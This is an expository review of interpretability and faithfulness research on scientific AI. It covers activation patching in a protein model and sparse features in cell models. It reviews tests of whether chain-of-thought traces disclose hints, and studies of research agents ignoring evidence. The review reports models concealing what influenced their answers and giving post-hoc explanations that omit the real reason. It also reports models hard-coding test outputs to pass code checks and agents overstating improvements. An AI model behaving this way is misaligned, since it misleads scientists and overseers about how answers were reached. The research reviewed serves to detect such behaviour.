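Removal shows whether a model needs a component. Activation patching tests whether a component is enough to restore an answer. A researcher runs the model on an original input and on an altered one that changes the answer, copies an internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the original output returns:

recovered share = (patched − altered) / (original − altered).

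If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 on the original input, 0.3 on the altered input and 0.75 after patching, the copied value has recovered 0.45 of the 0.6 drop, or 75%. Copying a value from an unrelated position serves as a control.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) applied this to Qwen3-8B, a language model they had trained to predict protein structures and answer questions about what proteins do. The model first processes a protein's residues, the amino acids that make up its chain, and stores internal values for each one. It then answers using only those values. The test had three steps.

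1. They chose 1,448 enzymes from outside the training data that the model correctly said had catalytic activity.
2. They replaced each enzyme's catalytic residues and their neighbours with alanine, a simple amino acid, and asked again. The model changed its answer for 32% of the enzymes, compared with 3% when they replaced random residues.
3. They kept the altered sequence but copied back the original stored values at the catalytic residues. This restored 90% of the lost answers. Copying back values at other residues restored 3%.

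A few stored values therefore determine the model's answer for these enzymes. But the model still called 68% of the enzymes catalytic after they had lost the residues that do the chemistry. Lu and colleagues note that an altered enzyme keeps its overall shape and family, which the model may recognise instead. Realistic mutations also rarely changed the model's answer. Of 699 single mutations known to abolish or reduce an enzyme's activity, only 12% changed it, compared with 7% of 475 mutations with no known effect. The model is unreliable for deciding whether a point mutation disables an enzyme.

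Sparse features may work better for that purpose. In ESM-2, an older protein model, mutations that silenced a concept feature at more positions caused greater loss of function in laboratory tests, according to *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*.

Restoring part of a model's stored values and removing that part can give different impressions of how much the model relies on it. For each of nine protein functions, such as DNA binding, Lu and colleagues found the direction in the stored values that separates proteins with the function from those without it. When they wiped all the values and restored only the part along that direction, the model recognised the function in 19% of proteins. When they removed only that part, the model still recognised the function in 88%. The direction therefore carries some of the information, but the model can also reach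 the same answer without it.

They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the stored values and replaced the values with its reconstructions. The F1 of the model's function predictions fell only from 0.781 to 0.774, so the 16,384 features retain almost all the information the model uses for these predictions. Only 13.7% of the features matched a known concept well enough to get a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. Some of the others may match concepts that the database doesn't record. Nobody has removed individual features from this model to see which ones affect its predictions.

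### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Most of the labelled features in RumiFold detect a protein family or a part that its members share. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) likewise found that ESM-2 represents proteins partly with family-specific features. A model with such features can predict a protein's function from what members of its family usually do, which works best when the training data include close relatives. RumiFold's function predictions scored 0.683 overall, but 0.508 on proteins less than 50% identical to any protein in the training data.

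Prot2Text-V2, a rival model that writes descriptions of what proteins do, scored 39.0 for overlap with the reference text, while copying the description of the most similar training protein scored 42.9. None of this evidence required looking inside a model. A biologist can search the training data for close relatives of the protein before trusting an answer.

Internal analysis has been more informative about models of cells, which are trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on two of these models, Geneformer and scGPT. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched known biology, such as the genes involved in cell division. Geneformer's predictions also depended on its features. Setting features to zero changed the predictions for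 matching genes more than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36 over 50 features.

The models still didn't seem to represent which genes control which. Kendiukhov tested this using experiments in which biologists had turned down individual transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. Only 3 of 48 factors produced a response in Geneformer's features that was specific to the factor's known targets. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this only to 5, so the weakness probably lies in the model rather than the autoencoder. Geneformer appears to have learned which genes tend to be active together. That is enough to group genes by function, but a poor basis for predicting what will happen when a drug blocks one.

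Attribution works backwards from a prediction to estimate how much each input contributed to it. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied it to models that sort blood cells into 22 subtypes. Genes that biologists use as markers of a subtype ranked higher by attribution when the model was right than when it was wrong.

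In every model, most of the credit went to the most active genes. One family of models reads a cell as a list of genes ordered from most to least active, so these models might be favouring whatever comes first. But highly active genes can also be informative, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that the pattern alone doesn't show that a model is using a shortcut. Shuffling the list would not easily settle the question, because a gene's position is the only record of its activity.

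They also trained a model to predict the effects of changing one gene, using simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which genes control which. One of the model's inputs identified the changed gene. The more credit this input received for a prediction, the more accurate the prediction tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.897, or 0.666 after controlling for simple properties of the predicted changes. A laboratory could use a score like this to flag doubtful predictions before running the experiment. However, the result comes from one model on simulated data, and by one measure the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average response.

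The same study shows that attribution can easily suggest a false discovery. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues imagined a biologist who knew the network only for the six genes that changed most in each experiment. In this setting, the attribution scores found genes that changed a lot, whether or not the altered gene controlled them directly. The scores seemed to pick out the genes that the altered gene directly controlled, and they beat two kinds of random control, but they did no better on the true network than on randomly rewired networks in which every gene kept the same number of connections.

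Models that predict gene activity from DNA can take a similar shortcut. Nagai and colleagues explain that a model trained on many cell types can score well by learning DNA patterns shared by all of them, while missing the ones that distinguish a particular cell type. They recommend testing such models by changing the DNA. Deleting a pattern shows whether the prediction depends on it, and inserting it into random sequences shows whether it is enough by itself to produce the prediction.

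Prompting a model to explain its answer is a simpler way to learn what it relied on, but the explanation may not be accurate. RumiFold can name residues as the basis for its answer, for example by stating that a protein binds zinc at a certain position. When Lu and colleagues erased the stored values for the residues named in such statements, 93% of the statements stayed the same, so the model had mostly not used those values to produce them.

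## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Lu and colleagues could check RumiFold's explanations because they could erase the values behind them. Most researchers see only a model's text, and many accept it as an accurate account of the model's reasoning. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

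Suppose a chemist asks for the yield of a reaction that gave 1.84 g of product out of a possible 2.00 g, and the prompt includes a colleague's note that the yield was 92%. The model writes 1.84 ÷ 2.00 = 0.92 and answers 92%. The trace is readable and the arithmetic is valid, but the trace isn't faithful if the model copied 92% from the note and would have given that answer whatever the masses were. If a model instead divides by the wrong mass, writes that step down, and reports the resulting yield, its trace is faithful but invalid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends studying both faithfulness and validity, because a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

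### Adding a hint to the question

One kind of test plants an influence and checks whether the trace mentions it. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a professor's opinion. If 40 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 of their traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 30 traces leave out something that apparently changed the answer. (Some answers would have switched anyway. If 8 of the 40 did so by chance and none of those mentioned the hint, the rate is 10 out of 32, or 31%.)

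Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that suggested answers and patterns in the example questions changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint on general-knowledge questions and on GPQA's science questions. Of the hints they followed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 25% and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

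Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, including all 198 in GPQA Diamond. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

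The table gives the results for five kinds of hint. The last column comes from a second method, which counted any trace containing certain keywords as a disclosure and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three judge models.

| What the hint tells the model | Cases | Disclosed (Sonnet) | Disclosed (keywords first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
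| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates in the Sonnet column are the ones a scientist is most likely to give by accident. For example, a chemist might write "my supervisor thinks it's A", or ask again in a conversation where the model has already answered.

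Nearly all the traces influenced by the professor contained a matching keyword, but Sonnet classified only about half as dependent on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keyword method (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet (68.3%).

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate in Young's test was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model explain the difference. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact hint and judging method, and comparisons between studies are risky.

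*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness in these tests is incompleteness rather than false reporting. A trace that omits the hint may still describe other considerations that affected the answer.

### Changing the trace

A tester can check whether the steps in a trace affect the answer by changing one of them, which hint tests don't show. In the yield example, the tester stops the model after it has written that the maximum is 2.00 g, changes this to 2.50 g, and lets the model continue. If the model then answers 73.6%, it used the altered figure. If it still answers 92%, it either corrected the figure or didn't rely on it.

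In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' written reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes. The effect on the models' answers varied widely by task. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović recount in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) that the effect also varied by model size. A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning more than smaller and larger models from the same family did.

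In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in each trace, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

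Human annotators disputed 40% of one subset of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, judging that the model had ignored the corrupted step, so the last figure may overstate the effect of the trace.

Jia and Mu attribute the pattern almost entirely to difficulty. At first they altered numbers only on GSM8K and used false statements in words on the other benchmarks, so they also ran the missing combinations. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. But on that same arithmetic, false statements led to wrong answers in at most 24.2%, so the kind of error seems to matter too.

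An error that a chemist finds in a model's reasoning trace is more likely to have affected the answer on a hard problem than on an easy calculation, where the answer may well be right anyway.

### Scoring only the correct answers

Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, since otherwise they could not tell whether the corrupted step had caused the error. This is reasonable, but it can bias the result. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its answer changes as it should after an edit in 36 of those 60 cases but in only 12 of the other 40. The rate of correct changes is 60% over the questions it first answered correctly and 48% over all 100.

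Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the gap. Let C be 1 if the original answer is right and A be 1 if the answer changes appropriately after the edit, with both 0 otherwise. Then

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

In the example, the covariance is 0.36 − 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.60 gives the gap of 12 points.

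Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems, where a program could compute the correct answer to every edited version. GLM-5.3's rate was 50.7% over all 1,000 problems and 58.1% over those it had first answered correctly, which implies about 43% for the rest. The gap was positive for all four models that made errors, although for two of them it could be due to chance. Harder problems, which have more operations to edit, accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap.

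The edits changed the problem, not the model's trace, and the model solved each edited problem from scratch. The rates therefore partly measure accuracy on similar problems, so they don't justify subtracting 7.4 points from other studies' results. But the formula holds for any test of this kind. A researcher who wants to catch wrong answers needs to know how traces behave when the answer is wrong, and a score based only on correct answers leaves those cases out.

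### Inserting a reason and asking for an explanation

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of test in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests for top-five lists, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that models almost always named, such as Einstein. At the start of the reasoning trace, they inserted a decision to avoid that item, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists have misused Einstein's name). They later asked the model to explain its answer.

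Three models answered each request 100 times with nothing inserted, 100 with the extreme reason and 100 with the plausible one, for 45,000 answers in all. Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the item was missing and counted how often they gave the inserted reason as their own.

| Model | Named the item: nothing inserted | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Gave the inserted reason: extreme | Plausible |
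|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text changed most answers, so the trace did affect them. When asked about the omission, the models usually gave a reason other than the inserted text, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

The true disclosure rates may be higher. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every answer with inserted text, which would include answers that had already named the item. If none of those answers counted as disclosures, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be about 63% among the answers that omitted the item. The strict definition of disclosure may also have lowered the reported rates.

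Lists of favourites differ from scientific questions because they have no correct answer for the model to recover. Gemma could recalculate a sum after a corrupted step, but a list of the greatest scientists doesn't have to include Einstein. The follow-up results are still a good reason not to rely on asking a model "why did you choose A?" after it has answered, because the reply is newly generated text and can leave out a reason that appears in the trace.

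### Hidden states or written steps

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning happens in the text it writes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations for why longer reasoning helps: the reasoning happens in the written steps, it happens in the hidden states, or the model simply benefits from more computation. Wang favours the hidden states as the default explanation because the written steps are often incomplete, changes to hidden states can improve reasoning without any written steps, and the answer can sometimes be read from hidden states before it appears in the text.

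*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that models can settle on an answer early in their reasoning. The researchers tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the first part of each trace in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states, prompted the model to answer immediately, and used another language model to judge from the text whether the model had settled on an option.

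On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could identify the answer. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between how fast the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and still 0.227 on GPQA Diamond, so even on hard science questions the answer could be read from the model's hidden states earlier than from its text.

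The rest of the trace can still be useful after an early answer, since the model might be checking that answer. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in traces where the probe's prediction changed a lot. Frequent backtracking therefore suggests that the model was unsure about the question.

The main evidence that written reasoning can show how an answer was reached comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR argues that ordinary hints are so simple that a model doesn't need to write about them. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were hard to decode. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning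 plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the clue.

That standard is fairly lenient. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a trace counts as faithful if it works out 23 correctly, even if it gives a dream as the source of the numbers. A stricter test is whether the trace mentions the clue, and the models did not do so reliably even when the clue was complex. The difference matters to a chemist, who needs to know whether a yield was measured or guessed as well as how the model used it.

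Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern on GPQA with 11 newer models. Some hints stated the answer, while others required a calculation, such as finding the option numbered (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. (X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, or option C.) Undisclosed use of simple hints exceeded the rate expected without a hint by 3 to 38 percentage points, compared with at most 5 points for hints that needed a calculation. Some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't or didn't try to decode them, so the small excess doesn't by itself show that models disclosed their use of these hints.

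There is also a mathematical reason why some tasks need a trace. A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on the accuracy of any transformer, the standard design for language models, without the content of its trace. On problems that combine a long series of operations in order, small transformers were always right with a trace and did no better than chance when the researchers erased it.

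The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang accepts that written steps can matter most when a task forces the model to spell them out, and METR accepts that traces omit simple influences. What counts as simple depends on the model. In Dhoot's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, while most of the other models could not. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was readable earlier in larger models. Traces should therefore account for less of what models do on routine questions as models improve.

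A researcher can get a rough idea of whether a model needs its written reasoning by having it answer a set of similar questions with and without reasoning. If accuracy hardly changes, the model could have reached most of its answers without the written steps. If accuracy falls sharply, the model needs the steps, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that such steps can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it.

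### Training models to rely on their traces

Rewarding right answers makes traces only slightly more faithful, and Yanda Chen and colleagues found that the benefit soon levelled off. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried changing how the model learns from the reward. They want a trace to meet three conditions: it contains enough information to determine the answer, it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it changes the answer.

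Ordinary training can strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning, or trace. In the most consistent method tested, only the trace's tokens contribute directly to updates to the model's parameters. Researchers used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It was as accurate as an ordinarily trained model and followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed one, its trace reflected the hint about 90% of the time, at least implicitly, while the rate for the ordinary model fell during training.

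The method made the shortcut easier to see but didn't remove it. The same happened in code repair, where models still passed visible tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. The trained models were small (1 to 12 billion parameters) and the tasks were mathematics and code, so nobody yet knows whether the gains extend to large models answering open scientific questions.

Jia and colleagues also found that the two families of test can disagree. On GPQA questions with hints, Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of the cases where its answer changed, compared with 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. But hiding the trace shifted Qwen's answers less than the DeepSeek model's, so a model can disclose a hint without depending much on what it wrote.

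### Reading the reasoning that products display

Many researchers never see the raw trace because GPT and Gemini models, and newer Claude models such as Fable 5, provide only a summary. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their study because they couldn't access the traces. GPT-5.5 had the most undisclosed hint use in Dhoot's tests, but a summary may leave out a hint that the full trace mentioned. It may also leave out a calculation step, such as a conversion from milligrams to grams.

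The explanation in the final answer is a poorer guide to how the model reached that answer than the reasoning trace is. In a rough keyword count, Young found that when a hint influenced the answer, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A researcher who uses an open-weight model should therefore save the trace along with the answer.

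However, full traces take a lot of work to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them long and repetitive, and lost track of how conclusions followed when the model revised earlier steps. They often searched the web and used their own knowledge to verify a step.

Checking is most worthwhile for steps that are right or wrong regardless of why the model wrote them. If the model divides 1.84 g by the mass of the starting material instead of the maximum mass of product, the chemist can see the mistake in the trace and redo the calculation. The chemist can also catch a misread unit, a formula that wrongly assumes constant temperature, or a yield taken from the wrong solvent, even if the trace leaves out the colleague's note. A trace with no visible errors is weaker evidence, because it may omit what influenced the answer.

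For calculations, the chemist can also ask the model for code and run it to get the answer, as Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The code produces the number, so changing 2.00 to 2.50 in it will change the yield to 73.6%. But the model still chose the formula and the inputs, and its reasons may not appear in the text.

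## How research agents use the evidence they gather

When a research agent runs an experiment, a researcher can check whether its later steps use the result at all. Ríos-García and colleagues did this in an April 2026 study. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some domains, such as simulating a material, mainly require the agent to carry out operations in the right order. Others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, require it to form and test hypotheses.

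Each model ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning before each action, while in the other it requests tools in a structured format and doesn't have to write its reasoning.

### Turning a run into a graph

In a hypothetical run, an agent has to identify the metal ion in a solution. It adds hydrochloric acid, a white solid forms, and the agent proposes silver. To test this, it adds ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride. The solid doesn't dissolve, but the agent still answers "silver".

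A second run starts the same way. When the solid doesn't dissolve, the agent writes that silver chloride would have dissolved and proposes lead instead. It heats the mixture and answers "lead" after the solid dissolves, as lead chloride does in hot water.

Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in traces like these. A hypothesis is a claim that the agent could revise, a test is an action that seeks information, evidence is whatever a tool returns, and a judgement interprets the evidence. A commitment is an answer that the agent sticks to without enough support. The labelling model then linked related steps, quoting the text that supported each link. (The paper lists "update" as another kind of step, but in the labelling instructions it is a link from an old hypothesis to a new one.)

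| Link | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| The silver hypothesis leads to the ammonia test | yes | yes |
| The ammonia test produces evidence: the solid stays | yes | yes |
| The evidence informs a judgement | no | yes |
| The judgement contradicts the silver hypothesis | no | yes |
| The silver hypothesis updates to lead | no | yes |
| The lead hypothesis leads to the heating test | no | yes |

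A program then searched each graph for 18 patterns. In the first run, no link leads out of the evidence, so the program counts the evidence as ignored. The graph also has no update, so the program records that the agent never revised its belief. The second run shows revision driven by refutation. If the agent had also added potassium chromate to a fresh sample and seen the yellow solid that forms when lead is present, the run would also show several independent tests of one hypothesis.

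The table gives the share of traces in which each pattern appeared.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left a claim untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

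(The figures for single models are averages over the domains. The appendix's text gives very different numbers for some patterns, such as 4% instead of 41% for Claude's revisions, perhaps left over from an earlier version.)

In one trace, Claude simulated the spectrum of an isopropyl ester and noticed that one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, while the matching signal in the measured spectrum came from three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

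### Reading the percentages

The graphs cover 626 ReAct traces from the 25,000 runs. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* An agent that collects 11 results and has a 10% chance of overlooking each one would overlook at least one in 69% of its runs. Longer runs give an agent more chances to overlook a result, which may be why Claude, which called the most tools, had the highest rate of ignored evidence despite being the most successful model.

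The revision figures also depend on whether the agent had reason to revise its hypothesis. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct never needs to change it, but its run still counts towards the 71%. A better measure would be the share of contradicted hypotheses that the agent revised.

The labels have a more serious weakness. Ignored evidence and unrevised beliefs are both defined by missing links, and the labelling model was instructed to omit any link it was unsure of. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed an agent returning to a result much later. The rules allow no direct link from evidence to a test, so if a result prompts the agent's next experiment without a written judgement in between, the graph can show the result as unused.

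In the paper's example of ignored evidence, an agent retrieved 20 candidate structures with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, including the correct one. It wrote that it was looking at the list and would focus on the methyl esters. It then simulated methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate, which can't have been on the list because its formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂. The agent did mention the evidence, so calling it "ignored" is fair only because the agent then chose badly.

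To validate the labels, three experts reviewed 25 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of steps and links, and with one another on 92.6%. However, they seem to have judged only the steps and links that the model had recorded, so the review is weak evidence about what the model missed. The experts also rarely agreed on which labels were wrong, which suggests that they couldn't reliably identify errors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.067, where 1 is perfect. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that kappa is low when nearly every label is correct, and they prefer an adjusted version that gives 0.853. The adjusted figure supports the view that most recorded labels are right.

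Hand annotation, which doesn't rely on the graphs, supports the same conclusion. Experts marked another 773 traces, one expert per trace, covering GPT-4o and Claude in both scaffolds. They found 1,465 places where an agent repeated tool calls without using new information, and 176 where it recognised a dead end and changed its approach.

An agent may update its answer without writing the update down, since models can settle on an answer before their text shows any sign of it. If the agent in the first run had dropped silver without saying so and answered "lead", the revision would not appear in the graph.

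Newer agents make this problem worse because their records often omit the reasoning. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) built graphs from 119 runs in machine learning and chip design. In these graphs, only the result of an executed action can support or refute a statement. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether experiments answered questions the agent had written down. Shi, Ji and colleagues explain that a model will score low if its record omits its reasoning, and that their method can't tell unwritten reasoning from reasoning that never took place.

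Their method counts revisions as a share of the contradicted ideas. In the machine-learning runs, the four models with scores from several runs repaired or explained between 43% and 67% of these ideas. The tasks and definitions differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 26% figure.

Shi, Ji and colleagues also used the benchmarks' logs to check some claims without interpreting the agents' reasoning. Of the experiments that agents called improvements, only 16% in one benchmark and 29% in another beat the run's previous best result. In the first benchmark, 60% of the follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real, because the agents had mistaken noise for progress.

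### Repeated trials and borrowed steps

An agent that succeeds in 60% of independent trials has a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of succeeding four times in a row and a 97% chance (1 − 0.4⁴) of succeeding at least once in four. The 97% figure is relevant to a chemist who can recognise the right answer among four, and the 13% figure to one who has to rely on every run.

The average success rate doesn't determine either figure when tasks differ. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 20% of the time on the other half, its average is also 60%, but its chance of four successes in a row, averaged over the tasks, is about 50%. A laboratory can therefore use repeated trials to find out whether failures are concentrated in a few tasks, which it could then do by hand.

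Ríos-García and colleagues measured this as part of an experiment in which agents continued earlier runs. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

1. They picked a successful or a failed earlier run of the same task.
2. They placed its first one or two steps in a new agent's history, or all but its last one or two.
3. They ran the tool calls in those steps again, so that the results matched the current state of the task.
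4. They let the agent continue from there, with no sign that it hadn't taken the earlier steps itself.

Giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate when they had to build a workflow. In domains that required testing hypotheses, early steps helped little, and success rose sharply only when agents received nearly the whole run. Late steps from a failed run cut the success rate to 12% or less in spectroscopy and ion identification, but agents predicting material properties still succeeded at least 40% of the time.

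The harm from failed runs is more informative than the help from successful ones, because a nearly complete successful run may already contain most of the answer. An agent that weighed its evidence well should sometimes detect that an argument it was given is wrong, but in these two domains it almost never recovered. A chemist whose agent has gone wrong is probably better off starting a new run than asking it to continue.

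In the hypothesis-testing domains, the chance of four successes in a row was below 10% without any borrowed steps. The paper describes this as compounding unreliability, but any agent with the same success rates would have the same problem, however carefully it reasoned. Even an 80% success rate, the top of the selected range, gives only a 41% chance of four successes in a row.

### The model and the scaffold

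In their abstract, Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. In their results, the 41.4% is the share explained by estimated reasoning ability. They tested each model on questions about each domain, then used item response theory to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability in that domain. Together, knowledge and reasoning account for 45.2%. Most of the rest comes from the domain and difficulty level (32.5%) and the individual task (20.7%).

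These abilities vary by domain as well as by model. GPT-4o correctly answered 95% of the reasoning questions on molecular simulation but only 14% of those on spectra. Some of the 41.4% probably reflects these differences between domains, so it doesn't measure how much a laboratory would gain by changing models.

The scaffold's 1.5% is also easy to misread. The table gives success rates for ReAct first and structured tool calls second.

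| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a surface for studying catalysis | 100% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Predict material properties | 73% / 100% | 73% / 53% | 0% / 80% |
| Plan a synthesis (easiest level) | 85% / 88% | 75% / 85% | 5% / 78% |
| Find a structure from spectra (easiest level) | 42% / 25% | 2% / 6% | 4% / 6% |
| Identify ions (hardest level) | 28% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |

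Whether GPT-OSS could build the surface at all depended on the scaffold. Malformed replies affected 41% of its traces, which probably explains much of the difference. The statistical model gives each scaffold one average effect across all three base models, so it can't represent a scaffold that severely impairs one model and helps another. The study also compared only two simple scaffolds, and it states that their scores don't show what more elaborate ones could achieve. Shi, Ji and colleagues cite other work suggesting that up to half of the variance in agents' scores could come from the surrounding software.

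On the hypothesis-testing tasks in the last two rows, though, neither scaffold made a weak model perform well. Similarly, the later study *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) reports that specialised AI-scientist workflows did not consistently produce better hypotheses about mechanisms than a general agent using the same model. Giving agents ready-made summaries of the evidence helped. Giving them a structured place to record their findings helped only a little, and such a record can't help with evidence the agent has overlooked.

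A scaffold can change what an agent writes down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent built around planning spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs, while a protocol that required updates tied every change of belief to a piece of evidence. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) argues that a system should make undisciplined records impossible to write, since asking for rigour in a prompt isn't enough. Either approach would make a run easier to inspect, but when an agent has to fill in an "update" field, its answer may not depend on what it writes there.

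### Changing the evidence

The most direct way to learn whether an agent uses evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with much newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. They edited each question's data file so that the evidence for the right answer either disappeared or pointed to another option, and confirmed each edit with a statistic chosen in advance. The table gives the results for three Claude models.

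| Data given to the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Original data | 95% correct |
| No data | 83% correct |
| Evidence removed | 35% of runs reported that the data couldn't decide, and 84% of those still gave the original answer |
| Evidence reversed | 61% of runs switched to the answer that the data now supported |

Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data used in one run. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

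Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also changes its answer or reports the gap when the evidence is removed, and switches its answer when the evidence is reversed. The Claude models averaged 41%, and the two GPT models scored 33% and 35%. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the cells, changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

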